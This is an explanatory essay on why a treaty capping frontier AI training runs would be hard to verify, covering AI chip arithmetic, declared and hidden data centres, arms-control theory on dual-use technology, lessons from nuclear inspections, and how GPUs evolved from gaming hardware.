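# Dual-use AI chips and data centres, and why they make an AI treaty hard to verify

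## What a treaty limiting frontier AI would have to check

Verification means checking that the other parties to an agreement are keeping it. Arms control has long relied on it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to make sure that their material does not end up in bombs, and in the last years of the Cold War American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile bases. Some researchers now propose similar agreements on artificial intelligence, particularly on frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability reached so far. These agreements would also need verification, because a party is unlikely to limit its own AI development while it suspects a rival of continuing in secret.

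Most proposals for checking an AI agreement start with the hardware. Companies train frontier models in large data centres full of specialised chips, and chips are easier to track than data or software, which anyone can copy. But the hardware is dual-use, which in arms control usually means that a technology has both civilian and military uses. Under an AI agreement, it also means that the same machines have both permitted and forbidden uses.

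### Chips, data centres and training

A current AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on its parameters, a set of numbers that runs to many billions in a large model. In training, a computer processes enormous quantities of text and other data and repeatedly makes small adjustments to the parameters to improve the model's outputs. Inference means running the finished model to get answers from it, as when a customer types a question into a chatbot. Fine-tuning comes between the two and is a shorter round of training that shapes how an existing model behaves. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, points out that newer "reasoning" models do more of their calculation during inference, so a rule about training alone may cover less of what makes a model capable than it once did.

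Training and inference both consist of a vast number of simple operations on decimal numbers. One such operation is a FLOP, and engineers measure the size of a training run in total FLOP. An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU, is a processor that can do many of these operations in parallel, quickly enough to be useful in a data centre. The chip sits on a board with its memory, several boards make up a server, and a network joins the servers into a cluster. A data centre is the building, or part of a building, that houses these computers. "Compute" is shorthand for computing capacity, or for the amount of calculation done with it.

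AI chips vary widely in speed, so analysts often convert them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would have the same computing power. Consumer hardware can count too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) calculates that 100 high-end gaming cards, which anyone can buy in a shop, have the computing power of 33 H100s.

### One training run, worked through

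The speed of a single chip helps explain why developers need thousands of them for months on end. NVIDIA lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations a second in a number format common in AI training. According to a footnote on NVIDIA's datasheet, that figure assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and the speed is half as high without it. That leaves roughly 990 trillion operations a second, or about 10^15 FLOP a second.

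Suppose a developer runs 100,000 of these chips for 90 days. They will not reach their top speed, because they spend part of the time waiting for data from memory or from one another. The share of top speed they reach is called utilisation, and 40 per cent is a reasonable assumption here.

| Factor | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 100,000 | |
| Top speed of each chip | 10^15 FLOP a second | 10^20 FLOP a second |
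| Utilisation | 0.4 | 4 × 10^19 FLOP a second |
| Time | 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds | about 3 × 10^26 FLOP |

A single H100 would need almost 25,000 years to do the same work. Ten thousand of them would need about two and a half years, by which time competitors would have moved ahead, so developers buy more chips. Harack and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the largest models require tens of thousands of cutting-edge chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, while Baker and colleagues wrote that frontier development was already near the scale of hundreds of thousands of chips early that year. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, the compute used to train frontier models roughly doubled every six months over a decade.

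Nothing in the table is specific to training, however. The same 100,000 chips could serve customers for the same 90 days. In a side calculation about storage costs, Baker and colleagues assume that a model uses two operations per parameter to process each token (a word or piece of a word). On that assumption, and at the same utilisation, a model with 70 billion parameters could process about two million billion tokens of questions and answers with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The chips could also do work other than AI, since NVIDIA sells the H100 for scientific computing and data analytics too. An outsider might know the number of chips, their speed, how busy they were and for how long, and still not know whether anyone had trained a model on them.

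### The agreement between the United States and China

Suppose the United States and China agree not to train models above a set level. The level might be a compute threshold, meaning a total number of FLOP above which the ban applies. The training run in the table would break any threshold below 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Each government must be able to check that the other complies, and that the companies on the other's territory do too. All other uses of the same chips would stay legal, including running existing models, training smaller ones, forecasting the weather and designing drugs.

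The agreement is hypothetical, but it is close to the one described in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024). Scher and Thiergart assume that both governments want the agreement to work, and also that either might spend billions of dollars to evade it. Both can be true because a state can sincerely prefer that everyone stop and still be tempted to continue alone, since the developer gets most of the benefit of a more capable model while the risk spreads to everyone. The agreement restricts the size of training runs, which Scher and Thiergart use as a rough proxy for danger because nobody yet has a good way to classify future AI development as safe or unsafe.

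The choice of rule matters a great deal for how hard the checking is. If the two countries had agreed to cap the number of AI chips that each may own, then, as Baker and colleagues observe, a verifier would need only a declaration of ownership and some assurance that there were no large hidden clusters. Nobody would have to ask what the chips were doing. A ban on one kind of training leaves the chips themselves legal, and so it brings in the question of use, along with several others:

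1. Which chips count? The definition should take in the chips that could contribute to a forbidden run and leave out the rest. An H100 is an easy case. Older AI chips, the best gaming cards and general-purpose processors with built-in AI functions are not.

2. How many exist? An inspector who has examined half a million chips does not know whether that is nearly all of them or a third. Production records are an obvious place to look, since a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips by the UN Scientific Advisory Board's estimate.

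3. Where are they? There are tens of thousands of data centres in the world and, Scher and Thiergart expect, only a small fraction of them house AI chips. A list of buildings is therefore a poor substitute for a list of chips.

4. What are they running? Baker and colleagues warn of "a large leap from locating a data center to determining how it is used".

5. What does the inspector learn along the way? A data centre may hold the parameters of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train, and a thief who copied them would have the model. It may also hold customers' data or military work. Harack and colleagues recall that Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared that they would expose the workings of his security apparatus, which foreign powers could then use against him.

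A treaty needs good answers to all five of these questions, because a state that means to cheat will look for the check most likely to miss it. Baker and colleagues conclude that the chance of catching a violation is roughly the chance of catching it at the weakest point. For example, perfect cameras in every known data centre would do little to catch a state that kept its forbidden cluster somewhere else.

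### Declared and undeclared facilities

Agreements of this type usually begin with self-reporting. Data centres that a state reports under the agreement are called declared, and any others are undeclared. The IAEA works in a similar way, checking first whether a state's declarations are correct and then whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapt this scheme to AI and identify several ways to cheat. A state could declare a cluster but lie about its work, for example by reporting three months of training as customer service. It could report only some of the work, so that a fully used cluster looks idle or half-used. Or it could leave the whole cluster off the list. Inspectors can look for false or incomplete reports at a declared site, but they don't know where to look for an undeclared cluster.

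This is an instance of a more general asymmetry. A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it. Harack and colleagues argue that proving it lacks one may take a great deal of evidence of different kinds, and that even then the state cannot show directly that it has no secret team. Under the treaty, one forbidden run at one site is enough to establish a breach, but inspectors can establish compliance only if they know about every site that could have hosted a run, over the whole period in which it could have happened. A government can therefore open a dozen data centres in good faith and still leave its rival unsure whether it has another.

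Inspectors can partly get around this problem because the stock of chips is finite. A chip they can tie to permitted work was not training a forbidden model at the time, so the more chips they account for, the smaller any hidden project must be. The training run in the table takes nine million chip-days (100,000 chips for 90 days). Suppose a country has a million H100-equivalents and inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them. The other 50,000 could finish the run in 180 days. If inspectors can account for 99 per cent, the remaining 10,000 would need 900 days, which may be long enough for someone to notice the project or disclose it. Scher and Thiergart want verification to make a forbidden run take more than a hundred times as long as it otherwise would. For the 90-day run, that is more than 9,000 days, so inspectors would have to account for more than 99.9 per cent of this country's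 chips.

That standard is demanding, and it gets harder to meet as the total stock of chips grows, because a cluster of any given size becomes a smaller share of it. Baker and colleagues caution that a small fraction of all AI compute could fall within the measuring instruments' margin of error. The subtraction also relies on knowing the total. If a state can make or smuggle uncounted chips, inspectors can account for every chip on their list and still miss those.

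### Large and physical, or ordinary and commercial

The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that frontier AI can be monitored through its compute, because frontier developers cannot do without it, large quantities of it are detectable, governments can physically deny access to it, it comes in measurable units, and only a few companies have enough of it. NVIDIA rates the H100 at up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them can draw 70 megawatts before cooling, which requires a large building and a high-capacity grid connection. Scher and Thiergart are cautious about searches for secret data centres but say they may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips.

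The opposite reaction is that there is nothing distinctive to see, because the equipment is ordinary commercial hardware. Unlike a missile silo, which has one purpose, a hall of AI servers has dozens, nearly all of them lawful. A visitor during a forbidden training run would find the same racks and cables as on a day when the servers were handling customer requests. Scher and Thiergart note that lost or stolen chips are also hard to tell from other computers at a distance.

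Both reactions seem right, but about different questions. Size helps an outsider find a building and estimate what it could do, but is much less help in establishing what it is doing. Size may also be less useful under a ban. Today's training runs are conspicuous because their owners have no reason to hide them and because it is cheaper to put the chips together, but a cheat might accept a slower and more expensive run spread across many sites. The 100,000 chips in the example could be split into twenty clusters of 5,000, and the chips in each cluster would draw at most 3.5 megawatts. It is uncertain how much efficiency such a run would lose. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case for verification, which is that it would lose very little.

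A state that wants to convince its rival that it is complying can admit inspectors, allow measuring devices next to its chips, or have some of its work re-run as a check. The argument that AI chips and data centres are hard to verify because they are ordinary overlooks this cooperation, since it assumes that the verifier stays outside. Harack and colleagues think that, with such cooperation, rules about what data centres compute, which cannot be verified today, could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Their forecast depends on equipment that engineers have mostly yet to build and test, and on governments letting that equipment into buildings they have good commercial and military reasons to keep closed.

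## How dual use makes arms control harder

Before AI data centres, other sites also gave governments good reasons both to inspect them and to keep them closed. Almost all technology is dual-use to some degree, and every modern arms control agreement has limited, or tried to limit, something with a civilian counterpart, such as ships, aircraft, rockets or reactors. Some of these attempts worked and others never produced a treaty, so dual use alone can't explain the failures. In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the political scientists Vaynman and Volpe attribute much of the difference to two properties of the technology. Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell its forbidden use from its permitted one. Integration is how far it has spread through the civilian economy and military organisations.

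### Detection and disclosure

An arms control agreement needs more monitoring when the military and civilian versions of a technology are hard to tell apart. Vaynman and Volpe grade this distinguishability by asking whether the two versions look different, whether factories make them differently, whether their owners deploy them differently, and how long it takes to convert one into the other. A battleship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, and shipyards build the two in different ways. The great powers could limit battleships in the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 without inspections because their intelligence services could watch each other's shipyards. Many military drones, however, look just like civilian ones, so a government checking a limit on them would need much better intelligence or inspectors with much closer access.

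The more widely a technology is used across a country's army and economy, the more an inspection can reveal about things the agreement doesn't cover. A technology with few uses, or one so expensive that few organisations adopt it, tends to be kept separate from other activities. A cheap and versatile one is used in many places, so inspectors also see what surrounds it. Vaynman and Volpe give the example of an agreement limiting armed drones. Inspectors would have to visit civilian drone factories to check that none was secretly building armed ones. They could also learn how many drones the country could build in a war, which production lines to bomb or sabotage, and how a commercial rival designs its power systems. A government might therefore refuse inspections even if it were keeping the agreement. Vaynman had studied this tension between transparency and security earlier with Andrew Coe.

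Together the two properties produce four situations:

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Few obstacles to agreement. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Inspections would expose a lot, but states need few of them. Example: warships |
| **Hard to tell apart** | States need close inspections and can tolerate them. Example: nuclear material | States need close inspections and cannot tolerate them. Example: anti-satellite weapons |

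If a technology's military and civilian versions are hard to tell apart but it has few uses, states can let inspectors in. If it has many uses but the versions are easy to tell apart, they can keep inspectors out and rely on satellites and spies. Neither option works when the versions are hard to tell apart and the technology is widely used, a combination that Vaynman and Volpe call a "dead zone" for arms control.

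### Evidence from past weapons

To test the theory, Vaynman and Volpe listed 24 technologies that states have used as weapons, or as platforms for weapons, since the industrial revolution. They graded each one high or low on distinguishability and on military and civilian integration. Then they checked signed agreements, and the records of failed ones, for signs of trouble with detection or disclosure. Some technologies changed character over time, so the list produced 29 cases. By their own assessment, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral.

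Such a good score calls for some caution because the same team graded the technologies, interpreted the negotiations and judged the fit, already knowing the outcomes. The dead zone also contains only five cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. Biotechnology did produce a treaty, although one without inspections. The data show that governments considered limits on cyber weapons, drones and space technology. For motor vehicles they show only that there were no agreements, which is weak evidence about verification if there was little interest in making one.

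Technologies that moved from one part of the table to another while the rivals stayed the same are more persuasive evidence. In the 1960s satellites did a few specialised jobs, and American intelligence could tell Soviet scientific satellites from weapons. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned strategic weapons in orbit and had no verification provisions. By the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it, and armed forces and businesses were coming to depend on satellites for many purposes. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to include the American Space Shuttle in the ban, and the Americans, who considered it a civilian vehicle, struggled to prove that it was one. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban was impossible to verify,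 and that inspections could disclose too much about American military and civilian uses of space.

Bad relations between the superpowers at the time don't explain why they could reach agreements on missiles but not on satellites. They signed the SALT II agreement on missiles in 1979, and in 1987 they agreed to eliminate a whole class of missiles under an elaborate system of inspections.

Vaynman and Volpe's theory describes the effect of technology with all else equal. They do not claim that technology decides the outcome, and they set aside the balance of power, domestic politics and enforcement, which can matter a great deal. The United States accepted a biological weapons treaty without inspections partly because it had already decided to end its own programme and thought that the Soviet Union had little reason to cheat. (The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale.) Vaynman and Volpe also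 hold the quality of monitoring constant. This is a sensible way to isolate the effect of technology, but it makes the theory less informative about AI, since many proposals for verifying an AI agreement depend on inventing better ways to monitor.

### Silos, uranium and fermenters

Some weapons are much easier to verify than others, and missiles became one of the easier cases once they became distinguishable from space rockets. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for its space programme and its nuclear missiles. The United States could find the sites by satellite but could not tell the two uses apart. When it proposed a freeze on missiles in 1964, it wanted to inspect both missile and space launch sites, and the Soviets refused. Later in the decade, military missiles moved into hardened underground silos, while space rockets grew larger and continued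 to fly from well-known launch centres. Silos are fixed and visible from orbit, and they have no civilian use, so under the SALT I agreement of 1972 each side could verify the other's missiles by counting from satellites.

Later treaties added on-site inspections. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes mostly simple methods. Inspectors counted missiles, measured their length and checked serial numbers. Under the New START treaty of 2010, they also counted the warheads on a missile after the host country had draped them with a soft cover to hide their design. At a few missile assembly plants, teams of 30 foreign monitors lived near the perimeter and examined any departing vehicle large enough to hold a banned missile.

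Uranium is harder to control because civilian and military programmes use the same machines. Natural uranium is about 0.7 per cent the isotope uranium-235, and enrichment raises that share. Most power reactors need fuel enriched to between 3 and 5 per cent, according to Vaynman and Volpe, while weapons-grade uranium is usually about 90 per cent. Centrifuges that enrich uranium for reactors can enrich it for weapons after some rearrangement. But the enrichment level is a physical property that inspectors can measure. IAEA inspectors weigh containers, use radiation detectors and send samples to a laboratory. They also wipe cloths over surfaces to pick up stray particles. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material.

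The IAEA bases its targets on the amount of material needed for a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, Baker puts this amount at 25 kilograms of uranium-235, though critics think a weapon could need far less. Inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. They can also check an enrichment plant as a whole. In 1965 Glenn Seaborg, head of the US Atomic Energy Commission, suggested measuring the electricity and uranium going in and the product and waste coming out.

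A fermenter is a vessel for growing microorganisms. A drug company can use one to make a vaccine, and a military laboratory can use the same model to make a weapons agent. An inspector could measure the vessel's volume and take a sample to identify the organism, but neither would show whether the work was for weapons. Vaynman and Volpe point out that the same pathogen can be useful for medicine, for defence against an attack and for the attack itself. Stockpiles and delivery systems would be clearer evidence of intent, but a state may not build them until late in a weapons programme. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. An attempt to add a verification system, which biotechnology companies strongly opposed, failed in the early 2000s.

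The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 suggests that such opposition need not defeat arms control. It provides for intrusive inspections, even though ordinary chemical plants can make warfare agents and chemistry is even more common in industry than biotechnology. Sampling helps, since a laboratory can tell the nerve agent sarin from antifreeze even though both are clear liquids. Vaynman and Volpe also explain that by the 1990s chemical companies were used to regulation and had few secrets that would much help a competitor. Biotechnology companies had new discoveries to protect. The companies that build frontier AI models seem much more like the biotechnology companies in this respect.

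### The chip, the building and the computation

Vaynman and Volpe expect the problems of detection and disclosure to be insurmountable for AI, mainly because an outsider could tell a military AI system from a civilian one only by examining its inner workings, which the owner would not want to show. A ban on large training runs would apply according to the size of the run, whether its purpose was military or civilian. A company that trained an enormous model for customer service would break the ban, while an army that used a small, permitted model to pick targets would not. For such a ban, we therefore have to reassess how easily an inspector could tell permitted activity from forbidden activity, and the answer depends on what the inspector is examining.

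Permitted and forbidden uses of an AI chip are about as hard to distinguish as they can be for any technology, since the chip's owner can switch between them by loading a different program. In their appendix, Vaynman and Volpe rate both semiconductors and high-performance computers low on distinguishability and high on integration. However, they leave both out of their data because neither is a weapon in itself, and they warn that states have had little reason to limit such technologies. The lack of a treaty on chips is therefore not evidence that one would fail. If a treaty only capped the number of chips, an inspector could count them and check their serial numbers without learning much else, as with missiles.

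An AI data centre is easier to tell from a warehouse than from another data centre of the same size. Its owner may also rent computers to banks, hospitals and government departments, so an inspection of one customer could reveal information about the others. These problems depend partly on how countries choose to arrange their data centres. The START I treaty required different types of missile to have visible distinguishing features, and some nuclear treaties restricted where missiles could be located. The United States and China could similarly agree to put their largest clusters in separate buildings, with no unrelated customers inside. Inspectors would then be less likely to see other customers' information by accident, but they would still need to determine what the cluster was computing.

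The hardest question is whether a training run breaks the rule. To answer it, an inspector must know how much computation went into the model. The straightforward way to find out is to examine the program, the data and the parameters, which the developer most wants to keep secret. If inspectors had to do this, the computation would belong in the dead zone, even though the chips and the building might not.

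Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states could restrict how a technology is used when limits on the technology itself are impossible to verify. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 did this for chemical and biological weapons, banning their use in war but not their stockpiling. They acknowledge that under this approach other states can respond only after the damage is done. This seems a serious drawback for an agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing at all.

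### Does AI have an enrichment level?

Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, argue that inspectors can infer the purpose of uranium from its enrichment level but could not infer the purpose of AI chips by inspecting them, because "computations do not leave physical traces". An observer may learn something from a chip's power use and heat while it is running, but an inspector who examined the chip afterwards would find nothing to show what it had computed.

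The total FLOP used to train a model resembles uranium's enrichment level in that it rises as the work proceeds. The resemblance is imperfect, partly because reactor fuel at 5 per cent enrichment is far from weapons material at 90 per cent, whereas a legal training run might stop just below the FLOP threshold. The bigger problem is that total FLOP, unlike enrichment, is not a property of any physical material.

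Suppose the threshold is 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A developer trains a model on 100,000 H100s for 45 days at 40 per cent utilisation, using about 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP. It then moves the saved parameters to another site and trains the model for another 45 days at the same rate. Each run is below the threshold, but the model has received about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in total. If a state enriched uranium in two stages at two plants, an inspector who had missed both stages could still measure the enrichment of the final product. But a trained model is a file that the developer can copy or hide, and it need not include any trustworthy record of the computation that produced it. An inspector would need reliable records from both sites and a way to connect them to the same model.

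Nuclear inspectors have a similar difficulty with plutonium. Vaynman and Volpe note that a stockpile of plutonium could fuel certain reactors or go into bombs, and inspectors can't tell from the stockpile which its owner intends. The IAEA deals with this by establishing how much plutonium there is, sealing it or watching it with cameras, and asking for an explanation if any goes missing. An AI agreement could require similar accounting for chip time. But inspectors who doubt the records can weigh stored plutonium again, whereas they can't go back and measure last month's chip time.

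Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse argue that nuclear inspectors can schedule their visits by estimating a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to produce enough material for a bomb, but nobody can predict AI progress with similar confidence. This is a good objection to a rule about what models can do, but a weaker one to a compute threshold, because the number of chips sets a minimum time for crossing it. At the same utilisation, 100,000 H100s would need about 58 days to reach 2 × 10^26 FLOP, so inspectors could plan around that. The objection would regain its force if better algorithms made smaller runs dangerous, since the two countries would then have to lower the threshold. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose putting the check on the AI hardware, with a secure processor that could block forbidden work and whose rules the parties could update. They think such a device is feasible,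 but engineers would still have to build it at scale.

### What nuclear inspections can teach

One argument against this pessimism is that nuclear verification also had to track dual-use items across whole countries, covering private companies as well as governments, and that some of those governments had the means and the desire to cheat. Baker, who did most of the 2023 study as a contractor with OpenAI's policy research team, takes this argument seriously. The study considers rules on training AI with large numbers of specialised chips, and proposes accounting for the chips much as the IAEA accounts for uranium and plutonium.

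Baker found no known case in about 50 years of a state trying to divert enough material for a bomb from a declared nuclear site under the IAEA's comprehensive safeguards. But Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria all built secret facilities while under these safeguards, which were not designed to find undeclared sites. Iraq did some of its secret work in buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting, and the world learned how close Iraq had come to a bomb only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991.

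The IAEA then negotiated agreements called Additional Protocols, which give its inspectors access to many more places. Baker knows of no major failure under these agreements but describes them as nearly untested against secret weapons programmes. The IAEA depends heavily on tips from national intelligence agencies to know where to look. The nuclear record is therefore more encouraging for checking declared AI data centres than for finding hidden ones.

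Baker concludes that the main foreseeable difficulties of verifying an AI treaty could be reduced to ones that nuclear arms control has managed, once someone has developed affordable ways to check AI hardware without exposing secrets and governments have set up a limited verification system that they can expand later. Nuclear verification started small too, as the IAEA began with research reactors and the superpowers allowed inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. By Baker's rough calculation, inspecting large AI data centres would cost about the same as nuclear inspections or less. The IAEA's verification budget was around $150 million in 2022. Baker made the estimate in 2023, and the amount of hardware to inspect has grown enormously since then.

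Baker also describes where the analogy with nuclear arms control fails. Enriching uranium scatters particles that inspectors can collect, and Baker sees no obvious equivalent for AI. Nuclear inspectors have never had to establish what software a computer was running. Governments had seen what nuclear weapons could do before they agreed to inspections. Some of the risks from AI are still speculative, so governments may be less willing to accept the burdens of inspection. AI would be easier to monitor in one respect, because fewer companies make advanced chips than mine and process uranium. Baker leaves open how much equipment inspectors would have to check and how much sensitive information they would need to see.

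If Vaynman and Volpe are right, how much inspectors would need to see is crucial. They argue that states accepted nuclear inspections because the nuclear industry is largely separate from everything else. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear technology, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of the country's defences. Baker answers concerns about secrecy by pointing out that the superpowers told each other where their missile bases were and let inspectors stand close to their warheads. This is good evidence that governments can tolerate disclosing locations and having foreign inspectors nearby, but weaker evidence that they would let a rival examine the data and parameters inside a computer, since the missile inspectors never saw the warhead designs.

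The two accounts are compatible, because Vaynman and Volpe hold monitoring technology constant and Baker hopes to improve it. If an inspector could confirm the size of a training run without seeing the program, the data or the parameters, AI computation would be much like nuclear material, in that its military and civilian uses would be hard to tell apart but governments could tolerate inspections. Baker treats such methods as still to be developed. Without them, the success of nuclear inspections gives little reason to expect governments to let anyone check what their AI chips are computing.

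## From graphics cards to AI chips: why the hardware does not reveal its use

Vaynman and Volpe rated semiconductors low on distinguishability, and the history of AI chips helps explain why. Nvidia's AI chips began as hardware for drawing video game graphics, which also suited other work because that work used the same arithmetic. The hardware has since become more specialised, which raises the question of how much an inspector could learn from the chip alone.

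### The arithmetic of pictures and neural networks

A computer draws a three-dimensional scene by calculating a colour for every pixel. A high-definition screen has about two million pixels, and a game may redraw them 60 times a second, so the computer may have to calculate more than 120 million colours a second. Each calculation is short. To find how brightly a lamp lights a patch of wall, for example, the program describes the direction the wall faces with three numbers and the direction of the lamp with three more, then multiplies them in pairs and adds the results. If the wall's numbers are 0.6, 0 and 0.8 and the lamp's are 0.8, 0 and 0.6, the sum is 0.48 + 0 + 0.48 = 0.96, so the wall gets 96 per cent of full brightness.

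Neural networks, the type of program behind current AI models, largely do the same arithmetic as computer graphics. Each unit in the network multiplies each of its inputs by a parameter and adds up the results. A unit with the inputs 0.6, 0 and 0.8 and the parameters 0.8, 0 and 0.6 produces 0.96. Units in a large model have thousands of inputs. A layer that turns 4,096 numbers into another 4,096 needs about 17 million multiplications for every token, and almost as many additions.

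Most of these sums don't depend on each other. The chip can colour the left side of the screen without waiting for the right side, and it can calculate one unit of a layer without waiting for its neighbours. An ordinary computer's central processor has a few powerful cores, suited to long chains of varied instructions where each step needs the result of the last. A GPU has thousands of simpler cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers at the same time. Its designers had pixels in mind, but the circuits work equally well if the numbers represent words, radar echoes or air pressure.

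### From games to data centres

Early graphics chips could perform only a fixed list of drawing operations. Around 2001 manufacturers began to let programmers write short programs to control how the chip coloured each pixel. Scientists soon found a way to use this for other mathematics. They stored their data as if it were an image, had the chip "draw" with it, and read the answer from the colours of the resulting pixels. In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers write general calculations for its GPUs in a version of the C programming language, without having to present them as drawing tasks. CUDA ran on ordinary gaming cards, so anyone who owned one could experiment with parallel calculation.

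Five years later, *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2012) did more than any other result to bring GPUs into AI. In it, Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton of the University of Toronto described a 60-million-parameter network that recognised objects in photographs. They trained it on 1.2 million labelled images in five to six days, using two Nvidia GTX 580 gaming cards. In that year's ImageNet competition, the correct label was missing from the program's five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. The program became known as AlexNet, and many researchers switched to neural networks and GPUs after seeing its results.

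AlexNet was too big for one card, which had only three gigabytes of memory. Krizhevsky and his colleagues therefore split the network in half across two cards and let the halves exchange data only at certain layers, because communication between the cards was slow. Nvidia, which had sold a separate line of GPUs for scientific computing since 2007, dealt with both problems in its later data-centre products. Its P100 of 2016 added memory stacked beside the processor and a fast direct link between chips. The V100 of 2017 added tensor cores, circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. A year later Nvidia also put tensor cores into its gaming cards, where they help to sharpen the picture, so some hardware developed for AI ended up in games.

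Nvidia's and AMD's AI chips developed from graphics chips, but Google and Huawei designed theirs for AI from the start. Google began using its neural-network chip, the TPU, in its own data centres in 2015, and Huawei's Ascend 910 came out in 2019. This difference in origin matters less for verification than it might seem, because TPUs, like graphics chips, multiply blocks of numbers, and researchers have used them to simulate magnets and fluids.

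### Telling an AI chip from a gaming card

Nvidia launched the RTX 4090, then its fastest gaming card, and the H100, then its fastest data-centre chip, in the same year, 2022. The company's specifications show how far the two lines had moved apart:

| | RTX 4090 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operations a second, without sparsity | 330 trillion | 990 trillion |
| Memory | 24 gigabytes | 80 gigabytes |
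| Speed of memory | about 1,000 gigabytes a second | 3,350 gigabytes a second |
| Direct link to other GPUs | none | 900 gigabytes a second |
| Sockets for a monitor | yes | none |

The H100 is three times as fast, but the other rows matter more for a large model. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes, which fits on two H100s or six RTX 4090 gaming cards. Training it takes more memory because the computer must also store information about how to adjust each parameter. A common method uses 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes in total, which requires 14 H100s or 47 RTX 4090s. The chips must keep exchanging results, and the RTX 4090s do so over the computer's ordinary connections, which are less than a tenth as fast as the H100's direct links.

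The H100 has also lost most of its graphics capability. According to Nvidia, only two of its 66 groups of processing units can run graphics programs. An inspector who opened the hardware could easily tell the two products apart, and one who found thousands of H100s could rule out gaming as the reason for buying them.

Gaming cards and data-centre chips still overlap in what they can do. Matching the 100,000 H100s in the earlier training example would take about 300,000 RTX 4090s. At 450 watts each, they could draw 135 megawatts, nearly twice as much as the H100s, and their slow connections would waste some of their speed. Training a frontier model this way is unattractive but physically possible, and gaming cards can be a sensible choice for smaller models. In 2017 Nvidia changed the licence for its gaming-card software to forbid most use in data centres, which suggests that the cards were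 useful there. Tom's Hardware reported in 2023 that workshops in China were taking RTX 4090s apart and rebuilding them with coolers suited to servers.

### Consoles and coins

Governments worried about the strategic uses of game hardware well before AI made it valuable. In 2000 Japan's trade ministry restricted exports of Sony's PlayStation 2 because it thought someone might adapt the console's image processing to guide missiles. American officials seem to have had a similar concern. An opinion columnist in the Hindustan Times recalls worrying with William Reinsch, who oversaw technology exports under President Clinton, that China could use the PlayStation 2 to model the explosion of nuclear warheads. This is the columnist's memory of a conversation decades ago, told as an example of a fear that did not come true.

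The next console, the PlayStation 3, did find a military use, but in the United States. In 2010 the Air Force Research Laboratory connected about 1,760 of them, along with some GPUs and ordinary servers, to make a supercomputer called the Condor Cluster, which processed radar images among other things. The consoles were much cheaper than conventional hardware of the same speed. An inspector could not have told from examining a single console that it was part of a military supercomputer. The consoles' number and location would have been a strong hint, since playing games doesn't require 1,760 consoles in one room. Number and location reveal less about the purpose of a hall full of AI chips, because such a hall has many lawful uses.

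A manufacturer might try to build a restriction on use into the product. In 2021 Nvidia began selling gaming cards that were meant to detect mining of the cryptocurrency Ethereum and slow down in response, but the restriction did not last.

### A formula for AI chips

Export law has to define which chips it covers, and the definition has changed along with the hardware. The United States once rated computers in millions of theoretical operations a second. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs US export controls, replaced this measure with weighted teraflops in *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). A group of countries that coordinate their export controls had agreed on the new measure the year before. Weighted teraflops count operations on numbers at least 64 bits long, the precision scientists often want for simulations.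 Neural networks can work with much shorter numbers. An RTX 4090 does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second but about 660 trillion 8-bit ones, so the 2006 measure would miss nearly everything that makes it useful for AI.

In October 2022 the United States introduced export controls on AI chips. The first version was based on both a chip's speed and how fast it could exchange data with other chips, so Nvidia made versions of its chips for China with slower links. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) then rewrote the definition of a controlled chip. It also simplified the calculation after a commenter complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, though the Bureau disagreed with the complaint. The Bureau justified the controls by arguing that advanced chips help to develop weapons of mass destruction,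 other advanced weapons and surveillance systems, partly because AI models trained on the chips can improve the design of these weapons and systems.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) sets out the current formula. A chip's score is its "total processing performance", or TPP:

TPP = trillions of operations a second × length of the numbers in bits

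A chip that does twice as many operations when the numbers are half as long gets the same score at both lengths. For example, 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both give 4,800. If the scores differ, the highest one counts. The rule uses the chip's theoretical maximum speed, taken from the highest figure the manufacturer claims, and excludes any gain from sparsity.

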